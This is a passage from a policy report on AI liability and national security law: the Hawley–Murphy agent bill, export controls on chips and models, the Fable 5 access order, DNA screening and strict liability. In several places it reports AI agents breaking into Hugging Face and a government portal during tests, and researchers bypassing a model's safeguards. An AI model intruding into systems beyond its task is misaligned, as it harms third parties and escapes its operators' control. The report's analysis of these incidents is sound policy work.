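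Prosecutors also choose which cases are worth bringing, and Masnick thinks the lack of serious damage counts against bringing this one. He quotes TechCrunch's suggestion that the department might be keener to prosecute if the agents had belonged to a Chinese company. Hugging Face, the main victim, has not pressed for a prosecution. The company's Clément Delangue said on 31 July that there should be a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes, but that Hugging Face would not take legal action for now.

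### The Hawley–Murphy bill

On 1 October 2026, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports. The main terms, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, are these:

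- An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss through hacking.
- A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
- The attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to block developers and operators that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence.

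OpenAI was both the developer and the operator in July. It knew its models could hack, because it was measuring how well they did. A case under the developer rule would therefore depend on whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable, and prosecutors would not need to prove that any employee wanted to enter Hugging Face. Expert witnesses could argue about the shared server, the missing classifiers and the decision to continue after the June alarm.

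The operator rule is less clear. In MeriTalk's wording, the agent "recklessly causes" the damage. An agent that the law treats as a tool can't be reckless, so a court would probably ask whether the operator was. Hawley's own words support that reading. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, a report on his plans from just before the announcement, he says users should be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way".

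The developer rule would be a significant change, because "had reason to know" is close to negligence. Murphy says the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly or face prison, but criminal law usually reserves prison for people who were at least aware of the danger. One clear advantage of the stricter standard is that it removes most of a developer's incentive to stay ignorant. If the law punished only actual knowledge, a developer would be safer not testing its models for hacking.

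Every frontier developer now has reason to know that its models can hack, so a prosecution would depend almost entirely on what counts as "reasonable safeguards". Testers switch some safeguards off on purpose, so a jury might need to decide whether isolating the test was enough. Developers of open-weight models would find it harder to defend themselves, because users can remove the models' protections. Bailey doubts that changing the hacking law would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology.

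The bill starts from existing hacking law, as Perault would prefer, but it would have courts assess how a company builds and tests its models, even models it never sells. This makes it similar to a model-level rule, although it would apply only after an agent had hacked something or tried to.

Congress had not passed the bill when Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) discussed it on 9 November, and Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI. Dickinson Wright also reports that a major AI provider has rewritten its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a contract may determine which company pays for a lawsuit, but it can't transfer criminal guilt to the customer.

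## How far do export controls and national security law reach?

Under American export law, a company that sends a controlled item abroad without a licence can owe a large civil penalty even for an honest mistake, whereas prosecutors need someone who meant to break in or steal. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes machines for chip factories, agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments that its staff had cleared under the wrong legal test, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Export law can also apply before anyone has trained a model, and in June 2026 the US government used it to force a model off the market within hours.

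### What a licence depends on

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the licensing system. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the user and the end use. The table shows how the rules in force since 19 November 2026 apply to a large order of Nvidia's H200 AI chips.

| Buyer | Licence needed? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
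| A Norwegian company, for its own work in Oslo | No | None applies |
| A Malaysian company in Kuala Lumpur | Yes | Destination |
| The Oslo branch of a Chinese company | Yes | User |
| An Oslo data centre that rents a lot of computing power to Chinese companies | Yes | End use |

Export controls can apply before there is a finished AI product. The H200s are subject to control before anyone trains a model on them, whereas the provider duties in the EU AI Act begin when a system reaches the market or enters service. Export law also covers "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so emailing a design abroad can be an export. Showing the design to a foreign colleague in California can also count, as a "deemed export", because the law treats it as a shipment to the colleague's home country.

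### The rule on model weights

The United States once had an export control written for AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule added entry ECCN 4E091 to the control list for closed weights, which the developer keeps private. According to *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (BIS, 2025), the entry covered models trained with 10²⁶ or more computing operations, and some weights produced abroad with American chips. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could still move such weights without a licence, except to countries under an American arms embargo.

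The rule did not cover open-weight models, or any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if the closed model was above the threshold. A developer that needed a licence to send a closed model's weights to a foreign data centre would no longer need it once a rival published the weights of a better model. This exemption made sense, because guarding a model is of little use when anyone can download a better one. But it also meant that a foreign company could narrow the American control by publishing the weights of a strong enough model.

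The rule went further on chips. It gave most countries an allocation, and BIS would refuse licences once a country had used it up. It also required the most trusted data centre operators to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months. BIS sent the White House a rule to remove parts of it in February 2026 but withdrew that rule in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). According to Pillsbury, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule covered by the Congressional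 Review Act. The Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, and BIS had not sent this one.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) formally removed ECCN 4E091 on 19 November 2026, so the control list now has no entry for model weights. General export law still covers unlisted American technology. A developer might therefore need a licence to send closed weights to a blacklisted company or an embargoed country, but could send them to most of the world without one.

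ECCN 4E091 applied to models themselves, but it would have addressed only part of the risk of model theft. Although BIS planned security conditions for storing the most advanced models abroad, a licence requirement does not make a developer protect the copy on its own servers in California.

### Chips sold, smuggled and rented

The US has restricted exports of AI chips since October 2022, but its policy has changed direction more than once. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. A rule in the Federal Register of 15 January 2026 then moved certain chip exports to China and Macau from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. According to Miller & Chevalier, exporters must meet criteria on security, testing and production.

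Smugglers avoid licences altogether. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little is known about the scale of smuggling. In a case that the Justice Department announced in December 2025, smugglers had put a fake company's labels on Nvidia chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and says that some of the chips involved may have gone to China.

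A Chinese company could also rent chips in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips while Chinese companies rented time in data centres there. To address this, the November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to those four countries and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. It also requires them for chips going to any data centre, anywhere, that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

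The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure, about 750. If each chip ran at 40% of a rated speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, 760 of them would perform about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used almost the same amount to train V4-Pro. A developer could therefore train a serious model while staying below the limit, but it would take about a year.

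Linked data centres count as one, so splitting the work across them doesn't avoid the rule. The rule also applies if a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that chip exporters must find out whom a data centre serves, and that BIS will presume an exporter knows of a forbidden use if the data centre won't disclose this. Operators that already served Chinese companies at this scale got 90 days to obtain a licence. Systems used only to recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

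The rule's legal basis is open to doubt. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote use, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority. BIS now claims that an October 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals and advises companies that broke it to report themselves, but companies that relied on the old advice have an obvious defence.

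The government may approve the sale of H200s to a buyer in Shanghai, who would then control them completely. Yet it restricts renting time on the same chips in Malaysia, where an operator can at least see the customer and cut off access.

### Have chip controls slowed Chinese developers?

The best evidence that export controls have constrained Chinese AI developers comes from the developers themselves. In leaked remarks, Liang Wenfeng complained about DeepSeek's chip shortage, and he had no obvious reason to slant those remarks for an American audience. Moonshot's trouble serving Kimi K3's customers supports the same conclusion.

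The strongest evidence against the effectiveness of export controls is that, after four years of them, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the frontier by only months. Distillation, smuggled or rented chips, and purchases that were legal at the time may each explain some of that closeness. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits and that the United States restricted a year later. V3's success is therefore better evidence of the gap in the first version of the rules than of how well the later rules work.

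Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls, so any estimate of the controls' effect involves guesswork. They seem to limit the quality of the best Chinese model less than they limit how much computing Chinese companies can offer customers. If so, the controls may give defenders a little more time before open-weight models catch up.

Critics argue that the controls backfire by giving Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in May 2025 and said his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. Huang has a motive to criticize the controls because Nvidia loses money from them, but the argument is plausible. A company that can't count on buying Nvidia's chips has good reason to adapt its software to Huawei's.

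But China wanted to make its own chips anyway. It set up a national fund for the industry in 2014, eight years before the American controls, and in September 2025 its internet regulator reportedly told large companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for them. Resuming sales might do little to stop the Chinese effort. The controls probably did increase China's determination to make its own chips, but those on chipmaking machines also made that harder. A senior Commerce Department official estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.

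### The order against Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

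The US government's directive to suspend access to Fable 5 was prompted by a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards, according to a company statement published by MLex (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and repair its flaws, and that these flaws were minor, already known, and detectable by other public models.

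Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, without public notice, that it now needs a licence. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip exporters about particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the published letter covered every foreigner, though it relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence users from a short list of countries.

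The legal question is whether a developer exports anything when its model answers a prompt, since the user never receives the weights. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. Its regulations also exclude compiled programs from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from them. Commerce could reply that distillation, which trains another model on the first model's outputs, makes access equivalent to release. A Harvard Law Review piece argues that this reply is unconvincing, because reconstructing code from a compiled program is much the same kind of extraction and the rule still excludes compiled programs.

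Rozenshtein suggests a narrower argument, that a model's answer may itself be controlled technology if it contains the information someone needs to build a controlled hacking tool. That would justify blocking such answers, but it would justify blocking every foreigner from the whole model only if the developer's filters didn't work, and whether they worked was in dispute.

One customer sued on 23 June, partly on free speech grounds. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that Commerce lifted the order on 30 June after a review. The lawsuit may therefore never produce a ruling. Fable 5 returned gradually from 1 July, while Anthropic could at first offer Mythos 5 only to American organisations.

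For 18 days, the United States could in practice recall a frontier model regardless of how customers used it, and do so faster than any procedure in the EU AI Act allows. But nobody outside the government knew what standard the model had failed, and Rozenshtein notes that the order could have kept foreign researchers at Anthropic from helping to fix the problem.

### Sanctions for distillation

The Trump administration has also considered sanctions against companies that distil American models. One option is the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. BIS can add a company for acting against American national security or foreign policy interests, without proving theft. However, a listing mainly blocks chips and software. If answering a prompt is not an export, a listing would not stop a company from using an American model.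 Even if it is an export, the "transfer stations" would hide the company's identity.

Z.AI is a partial test, because BIS added it to the Entity List in January 2025 under its earlier name, Zhipu. The company still released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and American agencies accused it of distillation that September.

Financial sanctions are harsher, since they can freeze a company's assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since January 2023, directs the president to sanction foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant thefts of American trade secrets. The government has sanctioned five Chinese firms tied to Linwei Ding, whose case involved confidential files. Distillation fits both this law and ordinary trade secret law less well. The fake accounts and stolen payment cards would be easier to condemn than the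 copying.

Such sanctions could still have an effect. If Moonshot were under a full financial ban, a large American host could not lawfully sign the agreement that Kimi K3's licence requires. The ban would be much harder to enforce against someone who downloads the free weights and pays nobody.

### Older powers that could apply to AI

Several American laws written long before modern AI give the president further options.

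| Power | What it could reach | Use on AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Information about companies' training and security; priority for government orders | Reporting duty for the largest models, ordered in 2023 and revoked in 2025 |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Dealings with foreigners, including some cloud services | Legal basis for the limits on investment in Chinese AI |
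| Screening of foreign investment | Foreign purchases of American AI companies | A Saudi fund reportedly had to sell its stake in the chip start-up Rain AI |
| Limits on American investment abroad | American money for Chinese AI developers | In force since January 2025 |
| Atomic Energy Act (1954) | Nuclear weapons data, whoever produces them | No publicly known case against an AI developer |

The Defense Production Act came closest to covering AI models before release. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Act to make developers tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. The reports covered plans and unfinished models, information that regulators still lack about internal systems. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In February 2026,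 the Pentagon threatened to use the same Act to make Anthropic supply Claude on the military's terms. The Act can therefore support safety reporting or weaken a developer's own restrictions, depending on who invokes it.

Emergency economic powers reach further than export law in that they can cover cloud services, as some sanctions on Russia already do. But they require a declared emergency with a foreign source, and Congress has barred their use against "informational materials" such as films and publications. Federal judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. According to the Harvard Law Review, a model and its answers are arguably informational materials too.

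Foreign investment screening could stop a hostile buyer from purchasing a laboratory and its model weights. The limits on American investment abroad use compute thresholds, much like the Diffusion Rule. They ban investments in companies from China, Hong Kong or Macau that develop a system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences. These limits restrict the supply of American money and expertise, but they do not constrain a developer with enough Chinese funding.

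The nuclear secrecy law is the only one here that directly controls dangerous knowledge. Information about the design of nuclear weapons is "restricted data" from the moment someone produces it, even if they never saw a government document. Read literally, the law would also cover a bomb design that a model worked out. A developer therefore takes a legal risk if it tests for this without the government, and Anthropic worked with the government's nuclear agency to build a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after others published similar material. Biology has no equivalent secrecy law, and its methods are public and have many medical uses.

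### The European dual-use regulation

A 2021 EU regulation controls exports of items with both civilian and military uses. It covers hardware, software and technology, and treats sending software or technology electronically as an export. Its control list has no entry for AI model weights, but authorities can require a licence for an unlisted item that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, to military use in an embargoed country, or to repression through digital surveillance.

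This partly offsets the EU AI Act's military exclusion, because the maker of a military AI system may need permission to export it from the EU. National governments grant the licences, so companies in different member states may get different answers. The regulation also has no general deemed-export rule, although it restricts some weapons-related technical help given to visiting foreigners. A European authority would have struggled to use it to issue anything like the Fable 5 order.

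### What a border can't control

Most of these powers depend on something foreign, such as a buyer, a destination or an investor. The Palm Springs bomber was in his own country when he asked a chatbot about explosives, so an export licence requirement could not have stopped him. These powers are just as hard to apply to accidents. OpenAI's agents attacked another company in the United States, and export law did not require OpenAI to isolate its test or act on the June alarm. The government might have learned about the research model through the 2023 reporting duty, but only if the training run was large enough.

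American export controls generally don't cover published weights, because the regulations exempt published software. The government could try to control weights before publication, but it would face a free speech challenge. In the 1990s it treated encryption programs as weapons, and a panel of federal appeals judges ruled in 1999 that a programmer's source code was protected speech. The court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. The case for treating weights as speech is weaker because people can't read billions of numbers the way they read source code, but no court has settled the question.

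The president and his officials also have unusually wide discretion. The 2018 law behind export controls exempts most BIS decisions from the usual procedure for challenging an agency in court. Rozenshtein mentions reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when the order came. Anthropic says it supports a government power to block unsafe models, as long as the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

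A government can also put trade ahead of security. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which closed an easy route for listed companies to buy chips through subsidiaries. It suspended the change within two months, during trade negotiations with China.

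## Which gaps could be closed by rewriting the rules on applications?

Defenders of application-level rules can answer much of the criticism by saying that legislators left some uses out. The EU signed the AI Act in 2024 and added two bans on sexual images in 2026, so it could add other uses too. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, makes this reply well in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). He would place each duty on whoever can still prevent the harm, and compares AI to driving, where governments set safety standards for cars, license drivers, and can take away a bar's licence.

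Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, prefers to govern AI through existing law in each industry but also supports concrete security requirements for training. His position suggests that defenders of application-level rules could count training and testing as uses of AI, because they are things a company does with it.

Rewriting the rules could close drafting gaps, which exist because a law leaves out a use, a person or a moment that it could have included. Structural gaps would remain however well legislators wrote the rules, because there is no use to name, the law cannot reach the culprit, or no single use causes the harm.

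### Listing AI research and security tests

A legislature could add a ninth area to Annex III for training AI models and testing what they can do. Developers would then have to assign competent overseers, keep logs and suspend a run that seemed to present a risk. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's on-call staff would have had a legal reason to stop the test run that had set off an alarm. The legislature would also have to narrow the Act's research exemptions, which would otherwise make the new entry ineffective.

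Defining AI research is difficult. Lorica asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline should count as self-improvement, and what should happen if the agent also runs the experiments and selects the best results. A broad definition would cover a doctoral student who uses a coding assistant to tidy her training script, while a narrow one would encourage companies to describe their work as something else.

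Security testing is easier to define. It could mean, for instance, running a model without its usual safeguards to measure how well it can attack computers. That definition would have covered OpenAI's July test. But OpenAI's trouble began with a spreadsheet task in training, and the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was looking up public spending. To cover those cases, the entry would have to include nearly everything a frontier developer does with an unreleased model, which would in effect make it a model-level rule.

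American legislators might also face constitutional problems. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) argues that a scheme to classify dangerous research would have to meet the narrow conditions for prior restraint, a government order that blocks speech before it is published. A duty to isolate tests and keep logs would not stop anyone from publishing, so it should be easier to defend in court.

### Stating that internal use counts

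One amendment to the EU AI Act could settle most of the dispute over models that a company never releases. The Act already treats supplying an AI system for the provider's own use as putting it into service. Legislators could extend this to general-purpose models and specify that a model enters service once staff give it tools and real work. The duties on testing, security and incident reports would start at that point. If legislators kept the exemption for less capable models, the change would not affect a small firm that sorts invoices with its own model.

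Rewritten rules would still not cover early training or anything a company could plausibly call a test. Regulators would also struggle to notice violations. Bastians and Herbosch say that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and that the unclear scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason. A clearer definition would help with that, but it would not help much with the imbalance of knowledge between regulators and companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes this imbalance, in which regulators find it hard not to defer to the companies they regulate.

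The *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), a proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require developers to report confidentially to the US government every quarter on how they automate AI research and how people oversee it. Material changes would be due within four business days. If such a rule had covered the message board that OpenAI's staff noticed by 26 May, the government could have learned of it more than five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI's leaders did not yet understand what the board meant, so the company might not have reported it. Outside evaluators could notice what employees overlook, and Lorica notes that Anthropic has started giving METR's researchers access similar to an employee's.

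### Banning weapons and hacking uses outright

A ban on using AI to build weapons or break into computers would add little by itself. Someone who makes a biological weapon already faces life in prison, and spies who ignore hacking laws would ignore this ban too. The ban also wouldn't cover the July breaches, because nobody at OpenAI set out to hack Hugging Face.

The ban would do more if, like the Omnibus clause on sexual images, it also covered companies whose products foreseeably helped with such crimes and lacked reasonable safeguards. That would include public chatbots. However, a regulator can usually recognise a forbidden image on sight, whereas instructions for growing cells look the same whether the reader works in a hospital or a weapons laboratory. Leicht points out in *AI Is Not A Product* that the general knowledge and teaching skill that make a model a good tutor for children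 could also make it useful to dangerous criminals.

A regulator would therefore have to test each model and its safeguards, much as it would under a model-level rule. Strict filters would also hinder biologists and security staff. The rules would still not reach altered open-weight models.

### How DNA screening works

Some of the most useful duties need not mention AI. People who want to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually need made-to-order DNA. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains how a supplier can screen DNA orders by comparing the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checking whether the customer looks suspicious. The supplier then fills, delays or refuses the order.

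Screening DNA orders should let a university buy the gene for a fluorescent protein without trouble, while a stranger who orders part of the smallpox virus to a private flat should be refused and perhaps investigated by the police. Screening applies whether the customer got help from a commercial chatbot, a stolen model or a textbook, so it can address misuse that no AI developer can see.

Many large suppliers already screen voluntarily. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a stricter national policy. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must use only certified suppliers when buying synthetic DNA and RNA or benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA inside a laboratory. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

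Certified suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of a genetic sequence) with software checked by NIST, a federal standards agency. They must also verify their customers' identities, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. Apart from limited offline use, benchtop machines may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

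### What DNA screening misses

The American policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, a drafting gap that a bill in Congress could close. *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), from Senator Tom Cotton's office, says the bill would require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* adds that providers would have to undergo audits and help detect orders split between suppliers, and that organisations could face civil penalties of up to $750,000. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind supported mandatory screening in a June open letter. Britain still relied on guidance in August, though ministers were considering a law, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*.

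Other weaknesses would remain even if the policy covered every American buyer. In *The US Introduces New Rules on Synthetic DNA* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*, Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that an attacker could order many short pieces from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch.

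Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), who write for a non-profit that funds and promotes screening, concede in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that new assembly methods make gene-length screening insufficient by itself. They also concede that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate unless those methods are updated. Such updates can work. In an October 2025 study described in Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep*, some AI-redesigned proteins got past screening software in computer tests, and screening companies shipped fixes before the study appeared.

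A buyer could also order from abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers. But Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their access to the American market. This seems plausible for suppliers with many American customers, but not for those with none.

### Checking cloud customers

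Cloud companies could do a similar job against hacking, because the most capable open-weight models are too large for most people to run at home. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. The November 2026 export rule already requires chip exporters to find out whom a data centre serves.

These checks reveal less than DNA screening does. A DNA supplier sees the dangerous sequence, but a company that only rents out computers may see just who is paying and how much computing they use. Looking further could mean reading customers' private data. A company that hosts the AI model can monitor requests more easily, and could ask anyone who wants help with hacking to prove that they work in security.

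Most of the customers flagged by a host's checks would be innocent. Suppose a host has one million customers, 100 of whom are criminals, and its checks flag 90% of the criminals and 1% of everyone else. The host would flag 90 criminals and about 10,000 innocent people. Checking only the largest rentals would spare most innocent customers but miss criminals with small operations. A spy agency with its own servers would avoid the checks.

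### Making developers pay without proof of fault

Gabriel Weil would hold AI developers strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even when they had been careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Courts already apply strict liability to such activities because they are uncommon and can endanger others even when people take precautions. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he says the two main failings of current American law are that victims must prove negligence and that punitive damages are too hard to get.

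Under strict liability, Hugging Face could recover its losses without proving that OpenAI had isolated its test badly or ignored an alarm. It wouldn't matter that nobody intended the attack or that the research model was never for sale. The EU's revised product liability law also requires no proof of fault, and it covers software. It applies to products marketed or put into service after 9 December 2026. But the product must be defective, and only individuals can claim, so a company like Hugging Face could not use it.

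Not everyone thinks the law needs to change this much. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, criticises scholars who assume that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for existing liability law. Ball would go in the opposite direction from Weil, protecting developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse if the developers accept oversight by a government-authorised private body. Lorica asks how a court would separate a fault in the model from a mistake by the company that deployed it. That problem would be smaller in the July breach, where OpenAI both developed and deployed the model.

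### Harms larger than a company's assets

A developer cannot pay for a harm that exceeds everything it owns, a problem Shavell identified long before modern AI. Weil proposes that when a smaller accident brings a developer to court, it should also pay for the risk it created of a larger one.

Suppose a company could pay at most $100 billion, including insurance, and its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's expected payment is only $10 million, which leaves $990 million of the risk to everyone else. Suppose the same fault also has a 10% chance of causing a minor break-in. If the break-in happened, the court would add punitive damages of

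$990 million ÷ 0.1 = $9.9 billion

to the ordinary compensation. The company would then have a financial reason to take the whole risk seriously, and it could afford to pay.

The figures in this example are invented, and a real court would have to estimate them. If it put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, the punitive damages would be ten times as high. In a commentary for LawAI, Weil calls such estimation a "formidable epistemic challenge". He also acknowledges that a developer might eliminate the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He would therefore tie punitive damages closely to how much preventing the small accident would also reduce the catastrophic risk.

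A start-up with $10 million could not pay such an award. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes Weil's proposal that developers carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. Lorica doubts that insurers could price the risks with so little historical data. Someone would also have to measure how dangerous each model is, which again requires testing the models rather than listing their uses. Weil accepts that liability after harm occurs has limits and may need to be combined with other policies.

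### Sorting the gaps

The table assumes that legislators adopt the best version of each repair and that companies within reach of the law mostly comply.

| Effect of a redraft | Gap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Close | Unlisted uses by law-abiding companies | A legislature can add them to the list |
| Close | Doubt over whether internal use counts | An amendment can settle it |
| Close | Private buyers of DNA in the United States | A law can cover every supplier |
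| Narrow | Accidents in training and testing | Logs and liability encourage care, but staff can still miss warnings |
| Narrow | Help with biological weapons | Screening misses some short pieces, foreign orders and other methods |
| Narrow | Hacking with rented computers | Checks miss false identities and private servers |
| Narrow | Harm from many lawful uses | A supervisor can watch one sector, but effects may cross several |
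| Not touch | Theft of model weights | The theft happens before any regulated use |
| Not touch | Open-weight models on private servers | No business sees the misuse |
| Not touch | Hackers protected by a foreign state | Nobody can enforce the duty |
| Not touch | A model its own developer can't stop | A deployer would have even less control |

Regulators' lack of information affects most of these rows. Reports and inspections would help, but a regulator can't easily check for an incident that the company has not noticed.

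Rules on models could help with some of the gaps that rewriting the rules on applications cannot close. A law can require developers to guard their models' weights, or to test for dangerous behaviour before giving a model wide access. Neither kind of rule would do much about a foreign spy agency that already has a copy of a capable model.
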